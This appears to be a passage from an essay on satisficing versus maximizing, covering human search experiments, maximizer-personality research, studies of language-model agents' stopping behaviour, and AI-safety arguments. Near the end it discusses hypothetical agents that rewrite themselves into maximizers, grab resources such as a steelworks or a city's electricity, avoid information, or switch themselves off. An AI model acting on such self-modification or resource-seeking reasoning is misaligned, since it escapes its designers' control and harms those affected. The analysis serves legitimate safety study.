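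The model's constant search cost is arguably too simple, but letting it rise as students tire would make the cost claim fit the results even less well. If each further sum took more effort, the students' levels should have fallen even faster during a round. Caplin, Dean and Martin conclude that the students may have been satisficing for Simon's original reason, using a rule that does reasonably well in many settings and not refitting it to each one.

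### Did the students just add up badly?

Caplin, Dean and Martin tested whether the students might have looked at every option but got some of the sums wrong. They fitted a model in which a student sees every sum with a random error and picks the one that looks largest. They chose the size of the error separately for each type of choice set, to match the students' actual choices as closely as possible.

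The errors had to be very large, with a standard deviation of about $3.50 for forty simple sums worth $4 on average. Even so, the model predicted much better choices than the students made. With forty complicated sums, it predicted that they would miss the best option 44 percent of the time and lose $2.48, but they missed it 81 percent of the time and lost $8.30. People who misjudged sums this badly would also have switched to worse options far more often than the students did.

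The order of search gives more direct evidence that students left options unexamined. About half worked down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best sum was near the bottom. In another experiment, which mixed short and long sums, many students looked at the short ones first. With seven-operation sums, students who generally worked downwards had passed over something better than their current selection in about 42 percent of cases. Examining one option at a time until one is good enough is therefore a fair description of how students searched the simple sets, but some seem to have skipped or skimmed options in the complicated ones.

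### Snacks in three seconds

*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) studied how people choose between snacks. Looking at a snack takes about a third of a second, which is quicker than working out a sum. Forty-one hungry Caltech students rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5, then chose from sets of 4, 9 or 16 while a camera tracked their eyes. They had three seconds for each choice and could lose $3 if they ran out of time. Afterwards, they could eat the snack they had picked in one randomly chosen round.

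The researchers compared three stopping rules:

- Optimal search when looking is free: look at as many snacks as time allows, then take the best one seen.
- Satisficing: take the first snack that reaches a fixed level, or the best one seen if time runs out.
- A hybrid: after each new snack, stop with a probability that rises with the time elapsed and with the value of the best snack so far.

Under the first rule, the chance of stopping should stay near zero until a student has seen every snack or run out of time, and then jump to 100 percent. Under the second, it should jump when she sees a snack that is good enough. Reutskaja and colleagues found neither jump. The chance of stopping rose gradually with the number of snacks seen and with their value. Even when a student was looking at one of her favourites with at least a second left, she stopped at most half the time. The hybrid fitted best,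 and its predictions were close to the students' response times and the quality of their choices.

The evidence against the first two rules is stronger than the evidence for the hybrid, which had to fit at least as well because it includes both of them as special cases. Differences between students may be a simpler explanation for part of the gradual rise. If each student had a sharp level of her own but the levels differed, the average over all students would also rise gradually. This can't explain the whole rise, because half of the students would need a level that even their favourite snacks didn't reach.

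However, the hybrid isn't far from Simon's own model. A chooser whose aspiration level fluctuates somewhat and drops as time runs out would also become more likely to stop as time passes and as she sees better snacks. The experiment rules out a fixed, exact level that everyone applies immediately.

The students also didn't use all their time. When choosing among 16 snacks, they looked five or six times on average and answered after about two seconds, although the threat of losing $3 was a good reason to leave some margin. In 69 to 76 percent of rounds, they picked the best snack they had seen. They did so 83 percent of the time when it was the last one they had looked at, but only 38 percent of the time when they had looked at four others since. A satisficer who takes a good option on sight doesn't have to remember where it was, an advantage that the usual models of search cost leave out.

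Other experiments have found that people search longer than satisficing requires. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, cite evidence from Stüttgen and colleagues that people keep looking after finding a satisfactory option, possibly to confirm that it was a good choice.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence for satisficing is weaker. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, used the browsing records of 152,000 people to study how they bought books online. A satisficer who hasn't visited every shop should buy from the last one she looked at, and a low price should make her more likely to stop. Some buyers didn't buy from the last shop, and the prices they saw had no effect on whether they kept searching. A rule of visiting a fixed number of shops, as Stigler's car buyer does, described their behavior better. But Dean warned that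 the data had little power to distinguish the two rules. Buyers also paid $1.99 more on average than the lowest price at the shops they had visited, so many probably cared about something besides price, such as delivery or a shop they trusted.

### Learning when to stop

People may come closer to optimal stopping if they can repeat a search. In 2020, Daniel Goldstein, Preston McAfee, Siddharth Suri and James Wright published an experiment based on the secretary problem. Participants played repeatedly with values from the same distribution, so unlike the chooser in the classic version, they could learn what a high value looked like. They improved substantially, and after a few games their estimated thresholds for stopping were close to optimal.

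This is good evidence for a modest form of the cost claim, in which experience brings a rule close to the best one without anyone calculating it. It also fits Conlisk's conditions for adapting towards an optimum, because the problem stayed the same from one game to the next. The students who chose among sums showed no sign of learning. Half of them did the rounds in reverse order, which made no significant difference to their performance. They knew the distribution from the start, so they had less to discover, and the size and complexity of the sets kept changing. A person who looks for a flat four times in her life gets much less practice than the participants in either experiment.

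### Language models that do well for different reasons

A language model may do better than people on the same task without deciding the way they do, so we shouldn't infer how it decides from how well it does. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) includes the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which the player draws repeatedly from four decks and has to learn which ones pay. All the models tested scored higher than the human participants. People and models both learned to draw mainly from the two good decks, but people used the two about equally often, while each model drew more from one of them, and which one varied between models. The game has no stopping decision, so it can't show whether a model satisfices.

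An agent here is a language model that can call tools such as a search engine and act on the results. Often, each search either finds what the agent needs or fails, and each failure makes the next search less likely to succeed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out the best policy for an agent that can also ask a human. Suppose the agent has already asked and is waiting for a reply. A successful search would save the fee for the answer and the cost of the remaining wait. If those total 5 and a search costs 1, the agent should keep searching as long as its chance of success is above one in five. The best rule is therefore to stop after a set number of failed searches, which is five in one of the paper's examples.

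### Agents that keep using a broken search tool

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether real agents stop in a similar way. Their agents answered questions that each required facts from two different passages. An agent could search a small collection of text and take up to eight actions, including giving its answer. In some runs the search tool was broken and returned only passages from other questions. In others it recovered after one to three failures, so giving up at once wasn't always right.

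After each result, the researchers asked the agent in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next. When the tool was broken, the agents called its results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Most also recognized useful passages. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7 percent of questions. On the rest, they nearly always kept searching until they ran out of actions.

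Stopping to answer would often have succeeded, because the models had learned some of the answers in training. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. When not forced, it answered only one of the 284. The smaller models were right 15 to 17 percent of the time when they answered at that point, and at most 7 percent of the time when they kept searching.

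An agent may also stop for reasons unrelated to its results, such as having taken many steps. To separate these from the effect of useless results, Zhang and colleagues compared runs at the same step. They took the chance that an agent answers when it has judged every result so far useless, and subtracted the chance that it answers when it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The difference is zero if the agent stops based only on the number of steps, and positive if it stops because useless results have accumulated.

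| Model | No extra instructions | Told how many actions it has | Told to answer after five useless results | Told that each search has a price | Software enforces the five-result rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | −0.17 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.33 |

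With no extra instructions, every difference in the table is negative. The original prompt didn't mention the limit on actions or say that leaving a question unanswered counted as wrong, so some persistence was reasonable. When the researchers added both facts to the prompt, the three smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last action. With sixteen actions instead of eight, they waited until the sixteenth, making about twice as many searches without getting more questions right.

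Waiting for the deadline is reasonable if searching is free, and it roughly follows the first of the three rules in the snack experiment. Charging for each search is a better test of whether an agent weighs the cost. Zhang and colleagues told the agents that each search cost 0.05 and a correct answer was worth 1, so another search was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than five percentage points. The three smaller models still answered at the deadline, which is strong evidence that they weren't balancing cost against benefit, at least not with the costs they had been given. Qwen3-32B began to base its decision to stop partly on its search results.

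The models weren't satisficing very well either. Simon's chooser lowers her standards when search goes badly, and an agent that did so would settle for its best guess after enough failures. Showing the three smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop searching. With a reasoning mode on, in which the model writes out its thinking first, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97 percent of questions when the tool was broken. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered 47 percent of questions before seeing any real results.

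Taking the decision to stop away from the model worked. The software running the agent counted the results that the model judged useless, and after five in a row it allowed the model only to answer. This raised average success by between 2.6 and 9.7 percentage points for five of the models, and they answered at the same point whether they had eight actions or sixteen. The improved system follows a rule of thumb and does no calculation when it stops, but the rule was optimized a little beforehand, since the researchers picked five because it scored best on a separate set of 100 questions. The broken tools in the experiment recovered after at most three failures or not at all, and the rule can end the search just before a slower tool recovers.

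The results held up on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. Most of the agents were small, however, and the most capable one, Claude Sonnet 5, did somewhat better. Its stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, but it still used up all its actions on 45 percent of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer.

Success rates alone would have hidden most of this. Telling an agent its action limit raised its success rate about as much as enforcing the rule did, and considerably more for Qwen2.5-7B. Only changing the limit showed that one kind of agent stopped according to the number of actions and the other according to its results. Similarly, in the experiment with sums, changing the set size showed that the students' levels were not calculated reservation values.

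Asking choosers how they decide when to stop isn't a reliable way to learn how they do it. Healy asks whether people whose choices look like satisficing know that they are satisficing, and how one could tell. The agents could say accurately that a search was getting nowhere, but what they said was only weakly related to whether they stopped. A designer who wants an agent to stop at "good enough" should therefore test whether it does, even if it can state the standard correctly and recognize when an option meets it.

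## People who seek the best and people who settle

Simon thought everyone satisfices, but some psychologists have since treated it as a matter of temperament, with some people wanting the best of everything and others content with "good enough". If people who settle are happier, settling might maximize wellbeing, even for someone who ends up with a slightly worse flat or job. That would be a version of the cost claim that counts regret and worry as search costs.

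### The Maximization Scale

Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, introduced the questionnaire that started this research. It has 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). A person's score is the average of her ratings. The statements fall into three groups:

- Wanting the best, such as "I never settle for second best."
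- Looking for alternatives, such as checking other radio stations while fairly happy with the one that is playing.
- Finding choices hard, such as struggling to pick a video to rent.

Psychologists usually call people with high scores maximizers and people with low scores satisficers. "High scorers" and "low scorers" are safer names, because the questionnaire doesn't show whether someone takes the option with the highest expected value or stops searching once an option meets their aspiration level.

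Schwartz and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 1,747 people in seven groups. Four groups were students, and the others were health care workers at a seminar, people at a train station and people waiting to hear whether they would serve on a jury. Most groups also filled in questionnaires about their mood or personality.

| Measure | Correlation with maximization score | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
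| Regret | 0.52 | 1,700 |
| Depression | 0.34 | 1,000 |
| Happiness | −0.25 | 1,600 |
| Life satisfaction | −0.27 | 100 |
| Self-esteem | −0.30 and −0.26 in two groups | 150 and 120 |
| Perfectionism | 0.25 | 220 |

A correlation of −0.25 is modest. Maximization scores account for only about 6 percent of the variation in happiness, so plenty of high scorers are happier than the average low scorer. Some of the correlation may come from the wording of the questionnaire. One of the 13 statements describes often fantasizing about a very different life, and an unhappy person might agree with it however she makes her choices.

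Other researchers have also found this pattern with the same questionnaire. *Maximizing as a predictor of job satisfaction and performance* reports that many later studies also found that high scorers were less satisfied with their lives.

Schwartz and colleagues suspected that regret was part of the reason. People looking for the best option can always imagine that a little more searching would have turned up something better, while those content with a good enough option can stop wondering. When the researchers controlled for regret, the correlation between maximization and happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08. But they warned against reading too much into this, because regret was associated with unhappiness in general.

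In another experiment, researchers tried to change how much regret people felt. Eighty-four students played a game in which they split sums of $8 to $15 with a computer that imitated earlier players. If the computer rejected an offer, neither side got anything. In one version, the students learned the smallest acceptable offer after each round, so they could see when they had been too generous. High scorers were less satisfied than low scorers with successful rounds, but the gap was about the same in both versions, even though high scorers should have disliked this version more. One possible reason is that they protected themselves from regret by offering less. When they knew they would learn the smallest acceptable offer, they offered less than half the money in 48 percent of rounds, compared with 36 percent otherwise.

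### Better-paid jobs and less satisfaction

Seeking the best may still be worth some unhappiness if it gets better results. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed students looking for jobs in their final year at 11 American colleges and universities. In November 2001, 548 students answered 11 of the 13 statements, this time on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers surveyed them again in February and May, though only 56 percent responded to the May survey. They then compared the higher-scoring half of the students with the lower-scoring half.

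| | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job they accepted (1–9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Bad feelings about the job search in November (1–9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Wishing they had pursued more options (1–9) | 5.09 | 4.52 |

The half with higher maximization scores earned $7,430, or 20 percent, more than the other half. Part of the difference arose because more of the high scorers were men and more had attended top-ranked universities. After allowing for sex, age, university rank, subject and grades, Iyengar and colleagues found that each extra point on the maximization scale went with $2,630 more in salary. If scores were roughly normally distributed, the two halves' average scores were about 1.7 points apart, which would reduce the difference to about $4,400, still a lot of money for a new graduate.

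High scorers didn't get significantly more interviews or offers. They relied more on outside information, such as career services, company rankings, family advice and comparisons with classmates. That reliance accounted for part of their advantage.

The evidence that high scorers felt worse is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Both groups were fairly satisfied, and they differed by about half a point on a nine-point scale. The analyses of salary and satisfaction included only about 125 students, who rated their jobs before starting them. High scorers were already more stressed and pessimistic in November, when they had just begun to look for jobs.

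Iyengar and colleagues argued that high scorers were not simply gloomier people. After allowing for how students felt in November, those who fantasized about other jobs or wished they had pursued more options were less satisfied with the job they took. However, a student who dislikes the job she accepted is likely to wish she had looked at others. The researchers measured this wish in the same survey as satisfaction, so it could easily be a result of her dissatisfaction rather than its cause.

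### What does a high score measure?

In *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) argued that the original questionnaire mixed up seeking the best with other traits. They wrote a new one with nine statements, three of them taken from the original. Most are about refusing to settle, such as "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes." Two are about wanting to consider every option, and none are about finding choices difficult. They gave both questionnaires to 191 students.

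| Measure | Correlation with the 2002 scale | Correlation with the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Life satisfaction | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Indecisiveness | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Effort spent on past choices, such as a car or college | 0.08 | 0.21 |

On the new scale, high scorers were more prone to regret but no less satisfied with their lives. The new scale was also better at predicting how much people said they had searched before making real decisions (last row), which a measure of maximizing should do.

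A second team, led by Gergana Nenkov, kept the original statements but analysed the three groups of statements separately, using data from more than 5,000 people. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) summarizes the results. High standards were unrelated to depression, happiness or life satisfaction. People who searched more for alternatives were less satisfied with their lives, and those who found decisions difficult were less satisfied and more depressed.

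Researchers then disagreed about which of these traits to call maximizing. By 2016 they had published 11 scales. Some measured only high standards, while another measured how much people search and how difficult they find decisions, but not their standards. Whether "maximizers" are unhappy therefore depends partly on which questionnaire is used. If maximizers are defined partly as people who find decisions difficult, we would expect them to have a worse time making them.

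Cheek and Schwartz proposed defining a maximizer more narrowly, as someone who aims to choose the best option and pursues that goal by seeking out and comparing alternatives. They treat difficulty and regret as possible causes or effects of maximizing, so researchers can test how each relates to it instead of assuming the answer.

They also distinguished wanting the best from having high standards. A tenant who insists on a flat scoring 95 and takes the first one she finds has high standards but is satisficing. If her brother views every flat in a run-down district and takes the best, which scores 60, he is maximizing, although his flat falls far short of her standards. Several of the scales can't be used to distinguish the two, or would even classify her as the maximizer and him as the satisficer.

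Unlike the economist's definition, Cheek and Schwartz's requires a maximizer to compare the options herself. Suppose a shopper wants the best washing machine and simply buys the one at the top of a magazine's ratings. Cheek and Schwartz wouldn't call her a maximizer, but an economist might, since the top-rated machine probably has the highest expected value for someone who knows only the ratings.

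### Do high scorers make worse decisions?

In *Maximizers versus satisficers* (2007), Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff looked at more outcomes than salary. They recruited 360 adults in and around Pittsburgh through social service organizations and community groups. Participants filled in the 2002 scale and a checklist of 41 bad outcomes that poor decisions can lead to, from ruining clothes in the wash to spending a night in jail. The researchers gave rarer outcomes more weight.

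High scorers reported worse outcomes, with a correlation of −0.26 between maximization and outcome quality. The link was about half as strong after Parker and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education, social background, other decision-making habits and performance on a test of decision-making skills. High scorers also did slightly worse on that test.

These results seem to conflict with the job seekers' higher salaries. A study by Evan Polman (2010), which Cheek and Schwartz describe, suggests one way to reconcile the two. High scorers had more good outcomes and more bad ones, just as someone who applies for more jobs can expect more offers and more rejections. A checklist of bad outcomes would miss the good ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Iyengar's high scorers got better-paid jobs without receiving more offers.

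Another possibility is that the 2002 scale doesn't measure careful search very well. In Pittsburgh, high scorers were more likely to say they avoided decisions and, surprisingly, that they made them on the spur of the moment. They were no more likely than low scorers to describe their decisions as logical and systematic. Parker and colleagues suggest people who put off a decision may end up making it in a hurry. That is plausible, but it is a better description of someone who has trouble deciding than of someone who compares every option.

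The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. People who have had a run of bad outcomes may resolve to get the best they can next time. High scores were more common among people with less education and those recruited in poorer areas, who often face greater risks with less money to fall back on. Similarly, Schwartz and colleagues suggested that people who are unhappy for other reasons may blame their choices and keep trying to make better ones in the hope of feeling better.

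Experiments give more direct evidence that seeking the best can make people less satisfied. According to Cheek and Schwartz, Jingjing Ma and Neal Roese (2014) put participants in a mindset of comparing options and aiming for the best. These participants felt more regret, were less satisfied and were more likely to return or exchange what they had chosen. Because the researchers induced the mindset, the effect can't be explained by unhappy people being more inclined to maximize. However, a short-lived effect on one purchase doesn't show that a lifetime of seeking the best causes depression.

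The effect may also depend on whether a choice is final. In a 2015 study by Rebecca Shiner, high scorers were less satisfied than low scorers after irreversible decisions but more satisfied after reversible ones, at least in the short term.

### Would high scorers be happier if they settled?

If regret and worry count as costs, the cost claim becomes the claim that a satisficing rule maximizes wellbeing. Cheek and Schwartz cite a mathematical model of this kind by Álvarez, Rey and Sanchis (2014), in which searching through every option can be best when there are few, but satisficing is better for wellbeing when there are many.

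Including these effects in the tenant's search for a flat shows why the correlations don't resolve the question. When each viewing took 2 points off her result, her best aspiration level was 80. If each viewing also causes her 2.5 points of worry, her best level falls to 70, so she should settle sooner. Holding out for 80 would leave her with 67.5 points on average, compared with 70 points if she lowered her level.

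But another kind of regret has the opposite effect. Suppose a second tenant doesn't worry about viewings but regrets every point by which her flat falls short of a perfect 100. An extra point is worth twice as much to her, because it improves the flat and also reduces her regret. Her best level rises to about 86.

| Tenant | Aspiration level | Average score of flat | Cost of viewings | Regret | Net wellbeing |
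|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels no regret | 80 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Feels regret | 86 | 93 | 14 | 7 | 72 |
| Feels regret but settles at 80 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 70 |

The tenant who feels regret gets a better flat than the one who doesn't but is less happy overall, the same pattern Iyengar and colleagues found among job seekers. Yet the tenant who feels regret is already using the best rule for someone with her feelings, and she would be worse off if she settled at the happier tenant's level. So even if high scorers are less happy, it doesn't follow that they would gain by settling sooner.

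A better argument for settling is that it might change how she feels. If she stopped comparing her flat with a perfect one, her regret might disappear, and she could net 80 points instead of 72. Ma and Roese's experiments offer some support for this, since encouraging people to seek the best increased their regret. The cost claim would then be true of her and the process claim false, as with Pettit and Brennan's habit of aiming for "good enough".

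To find out, researchers would need to assign people different stopping rules and track their wellbeing through both the search and its results. They would also need to measure worry and regret separately, because almost any aspiration level is optimal for some assumed mix of such drawbacks.

The answer also depends on what we count as wellbeing. The low-scoring job seekers got lower salaries but were more satisfied when they accepted their jobs. The students gave these ratings before they started work, so the ratings can't reflect what a higher salary would later buy or how the students would feel about the job once they were used to it.

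Even if low scorers were happier, satisficing might not be the reason, because a low score doesn't mean that someone uses an aspiration level. A person can score low because she sticks to familiar brands, takes whatever is nearest or finds it easy to see which option is best. Some later questionnaires cover satisficing directly. One by Raffaella Misuraca and colleagues (2015) includes the statement "In choosing between alternatives, I stop at the first that works for me." This is closer to Simon's idea, but people may still be wrong about how they choose.

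High scorers also limit their searches. At the top-ranked universities, the typical high scorer and the typical low scorer both planned to apply for 30 jobs. At the other universities, the typical high scorer planned 20 applications and the typical low scorer ten. Some of the high scorers may have been satisficers with higher aspiration levels. To find out, researchers would have to record their searches, as in the laboratory experiments with sums and snacks.

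### Why human regret tells us little about AI

A person who seeks the best may feel worse because of the options she turned down. A program that returns the best of 32 answers uses computation to produce them all, but rejecting the other 31 doesn't lower the chosen answer's score. A designer could add a penalty for rejected answers, but that choice is separate from whether the program takes the best answer or the first acceptable one. We therefore can't infer from the findings about people which rule an AI system uses, or that it would do better by settling.

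A language model could fill in the Maximization Scale, and its answers might well include regret about its choices, because it learned from text written by people who express such regret. But, as with the agents that had a broken search tool, its answers may be a poor guide to when it stops searching.

Parker and colleagues wondered whether job seekers who try to maximize concentrate on salary because it is easy to compare, and neglect other things that make a job satisfying. This suggestion is more relevant to AI, because salary would then be a proxy, and choosing the job with the highest salary could lead to a worse job overall. The job-seeker study can't show whether this happened, because salary was the only feature of the accepted jobs that it recorded.

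## The view that an AI satisficer is, or becomes, a maximizer

Whether an AI satisficer is already a maximizer depends on how its designer writes down "good enough". Suppose a system makes paperclips, the stock product in this literature. Let U be the number it makes and t its target, here 9. E[U] is the expected number of paperclips, and P(U ≥ t) is the probability of making at least t. Writers on AI have called at least three designs satisficers:

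- A threshold satisficer accepts any plan with E[U] ≥ t.
- A capped maximizer takes the plan with the highest E[min(U, t)], so paperclips beyond the ninth count for nothing.
- A success maximizer takes the plan with the highest P(U ≥ t), so eight paperclips are worth no more than none.

| Plan | E[U] | E[min(U, 9)] | P(U ≥ 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| A 99% chance of ten, otherwise none | 9.9 | 8.91 | 0.99 |
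| Eight for certain | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A 10^-100 chance of 10^101, otherwise none | 10 | 9 × 10^-100 | 10^-100 |

The threshold satisficer accepts every plan here except the safe plan for eight paperclips. The capped maximizer ranks the wild gamble last. The success maximizer prefers the gamble to the safe plan, because eight paperclips fall short of the target and the gamble might reach it.

The capped maximizer and the success maximizer are maximizers in the full sense. Each computes which plan scores highest on a utility function with an upper limit, so the process claim is true of them by construction. Both also score higher when success is more certain. If a plan yields either nine paperclips or none, raising its chance of success from 99 percent to 99.99 percent raises the capped maximizer's score from 8.91 to 8.9991 and the success maximizer's from 0.99 to 0.9999. These gains are tiny,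 but neither function subtracts anything for the resources used, so either system would use a city's electricity to get them if it could.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. A designer could subtract a penalty for effort from the score, and the agent would then stop once the penalty for another check exceeded its benefit. But the designer has to list every drawback to penalize, and the agent will ignore any that are missing.

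The threshold satisficer has no such reason to keep checking, because a 90 percent chance of ten paperclips has an expected value of nine, which is enough. Its weakness is that it may also accept the gamble in the bottom row. A 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten, but it will almost certainly produce nothing. Simon's 1953 draft listed a rule of this kind, in which a large enough prize makes up for any risk.

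One fix is to set the threshold on the probability of success instead, so that the agent accepts any plan with, say, at least a 95 percent chance of making nine paperclips. This agent rejects the gamble and gains nothing by raising its chance of success from 99 percent to 99.99 percent. It is still a threshold satisficer, with a utility of 1 if it reaches nine paperclips and 0 otherwise, and a target expected utility of 0.95.

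Neither version specifies which acceptable plan the agent takes. It could order a box from a stationer, bend some wire or seize a steelworks, and all three might be acceptable. A maximizer rarely faces such ties, but a satisficer with an easy target faces them constantly. Simon's chooser takes the first acceptable option it finds, so its behaviour depends on the order in which it searches. Other writers have the agent pick at random. Much of what follows depends on which selection rule is used.

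### Armstrong's argument

The best-known case for the stability claim is a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). It concerns a threshold satisficer that can rewrite its own code. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent accepts any plan that brings E[U] up to t, and rewriting itself counts as a plan.
2. A maximizer of U produces at least as much expected U as a satisficer in the same position. Whenever the two would decide differently, the satisficer's decision has the lower expected value.
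3. So if the satisficer has some strategy S that meets its target, it can also meet the target by becoming a maximizer and leaving S to its new self.
4. If S is complicated and rewriting is simple, becoming a maximizer is the easier way.

Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their programmers find an extremely good way to forbid the move to maximizing and all its variants.

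The comparison between the two agents holds only if they know the same things, have the same computing power and get the same treatment from everyone else. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers, and those cases may be common. A commenter pointed out that an agent with modest demands provokes less opposition than one that wants everything. A clever maximizer could make modest demands too, but if others can inspect its code, they will know that it intends to ask for more later. The comparison also leaves out the time and computation needed to find the best plan. A maximizer that spends all morning planning its route can deliver fewer parcels than a satisficer that plans for five minutes.

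Even if we grant the comparison, it shows only that becoming a maximizer is permissible for the satisficer, not that the satisficer would want to become one. Ordering a box of paperclips is also permissible. The conclusion that the satisficer will become a maximizer depends entirely on the claim that rewriting is easier, which matters only if the agent cares about ease or at least comes across easy plans first.

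It's also unclear how much work the rewriting saves. The maximizer still has to find S or something better, so the rewrite just passes the planning to the next version of the agent. The satisficer gains if it can count the target as met before either version has done the planning, because a maximizer would surely meet it. That is more plausible for a hard target than for an easy one. An agent that has to cure a disease may well think of building a better planner before it finds a cure, but one that needs nine paperclips will probably think of buying them first.

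### The game show

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has a reason to become a maximizer, beyond merely being permitted to. Sally, a threshold satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she goes home with eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten.

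Sally knows that if she wins the toss, she will take the nine, because nine is good enough. Her expected total is therefore

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine and wait for the ten, so she would expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Remaining as she is misses the target, and becoming a maximizer meets it. She rewrites herself before the show starts.

The arithmetic is right, and it doesn't depend much on how Sally breaks ties. If she tossed another coin to decide whether to refuse the nine, she would expect 8.75, which is still too little. But the example needs a target in a narrow range, higher than she can expect to reach by satisficing but within a maximizer's reach. She has no reason to change if the target is 8.5 or less, and becoming a maximizer doesn't help if it is above 9.

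Even then, she needn't become a maximizer. She could raise her target to ten for the evening. She would then refuse the nine, take the ten and expect nine paperclips overall, exactly as the maximizer does. Or she could make a single promise to refuse the first prize. Either change would make her act like a maximizer on the show, but not at work the next day. Simon's chooser could also lower the target to 8.5 on finding that nine is hard to get.

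Another commenter pointed out that Sally could choose a whole strategy before the toss and stick to it, instead of judging each move when she comes to it. The strategy "refuse the nine" then meets her target, so she doesn't need to rewrite anything. Armstrong agreed, but took this as support for his view, because an agent that chooses whole strategies will often behave like a maximizer already. However, such an agent resembles a maximizer only to the extent that its target is demanding. On the show, it has to choose the best strategy because no other reaches nine. With a target of 8.5, taking the nine and refusing it are both acceptable, and the agent can choose between them however it usually does.

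The example also shows why the definition matters. A capped maximizer with the same target scores 8.5 whether it takes nine paperclips or ten after winning, because the tenth adds nothing to its score. It therefore has no reason to become a maximizer of U. Armstrong and one of his critics argued at length about which design should be called a "satisficer", but eventually agreed on the substance. In Armstrong's view, agents that stop at a level of expected utility tend to become maximizers. Agents with a capped utility function already maximize that function.

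### An agent that is already satisfied

Several commenters objected that if remaining a satisficer is good enough, the agent has no need to become anything else. Someone replied under the post that becoming a maximizer would in itself satisfy the agent, while staying as it is might not. They added that if the agent could be sure of staying satisfied forever without changing, it would be content never to do anything.

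That last step doesn't always follow. The agent may expect to meet its target because it is going to do some ordinary work. Someone who is confident of finishing a report by Friday still has a reason to write it. So the objection holds for an agent that already has a workable plan, but not for one in Sally's position.

A designer might try to strengthen the objection by requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold at all times. But bad news lowers expected utility. According to the same thread, the safest course for an agent that has reached its threshold is therefore to blind itself or switch itself off, so that no further information can lower its estimate. Such an agent is not a maximizer, but it would be of little use for anything that needs supervision.

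### Penalizing the agent for doing too well

If the problem is that maximizing always counts as acceptable, a designer can try to make it unacceptable. A later commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post proposed an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would not choose to become a maximizer of U, because a maximizer would push the expected number far above 11.

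Armstrong (2017) described a design of this kind, the "doubly-bounded satisficer", in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*. The agent aims to keep the expected value of its utility function, E[U], between two bounds. In a companion post, *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), he explained why the upper bound matters. With only a lower bound, a policy with higher expected utility than another does at least as well against that bound, so a satisficer may always take it. With an upper bound as well, the policy with higher expected utility can fail by exceeding that bound when the other policy would have succeeded.

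The companion post has an example in which such an agent can't even pass for a maximizer. Three actions give a utility of 0, 5 and 10. Someone will remove one of them at random, and the agent has to decide in advance how it would choose from each remaining pair. It wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. There are eight ways to make the three choices, and only two of them work:

| Policy | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 10 and 0 | Average |
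|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that works | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The other that works | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| A maximizer's | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8⅓ |

The choices in both policies that work are circular, like those of the tenant who took Ash over Birch, Birch over Cedar, and Cedar over Ash, so no strict ranking of the three actions fits them. Choosing at random from each pair also averages 5 and is equally acceptable.

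So some agents that can rewrite themselves have no reason to become maximizers of their own utility function. But this offers little reassurance. Armstrong notes that an agent facing no uncertainty can turn itself into a maximizer of a different function, which gives 1 to outcomes between the bounds and 0 to everything else. Such an agent is similar to the success maximizer and would also check endlessly.

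The bounds also apply to an average, and an agent can reach an average by mixing extremes. Suppose the agent can build a maximizer that would make a million paperclips. Building it with a probability of one in 100,000, and otherwise doing nothing, gives an expected ten paperclips, which is between 8 and 11. Armstrong says the design's main failing is that it doesn't rule out an extreme policy mixed with a useless one. The design can also give the agent a reason to avoid learning things. An agent that wants its estimate to stay in the middle of a range does better not to watch a video recording that would settle the question. Armstrong calls the design "not useful for anything directly" and offers it as a counterexample to the idea that every agent able to change itself ends up maximizing.

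### Building a maximizer instead of becoming one

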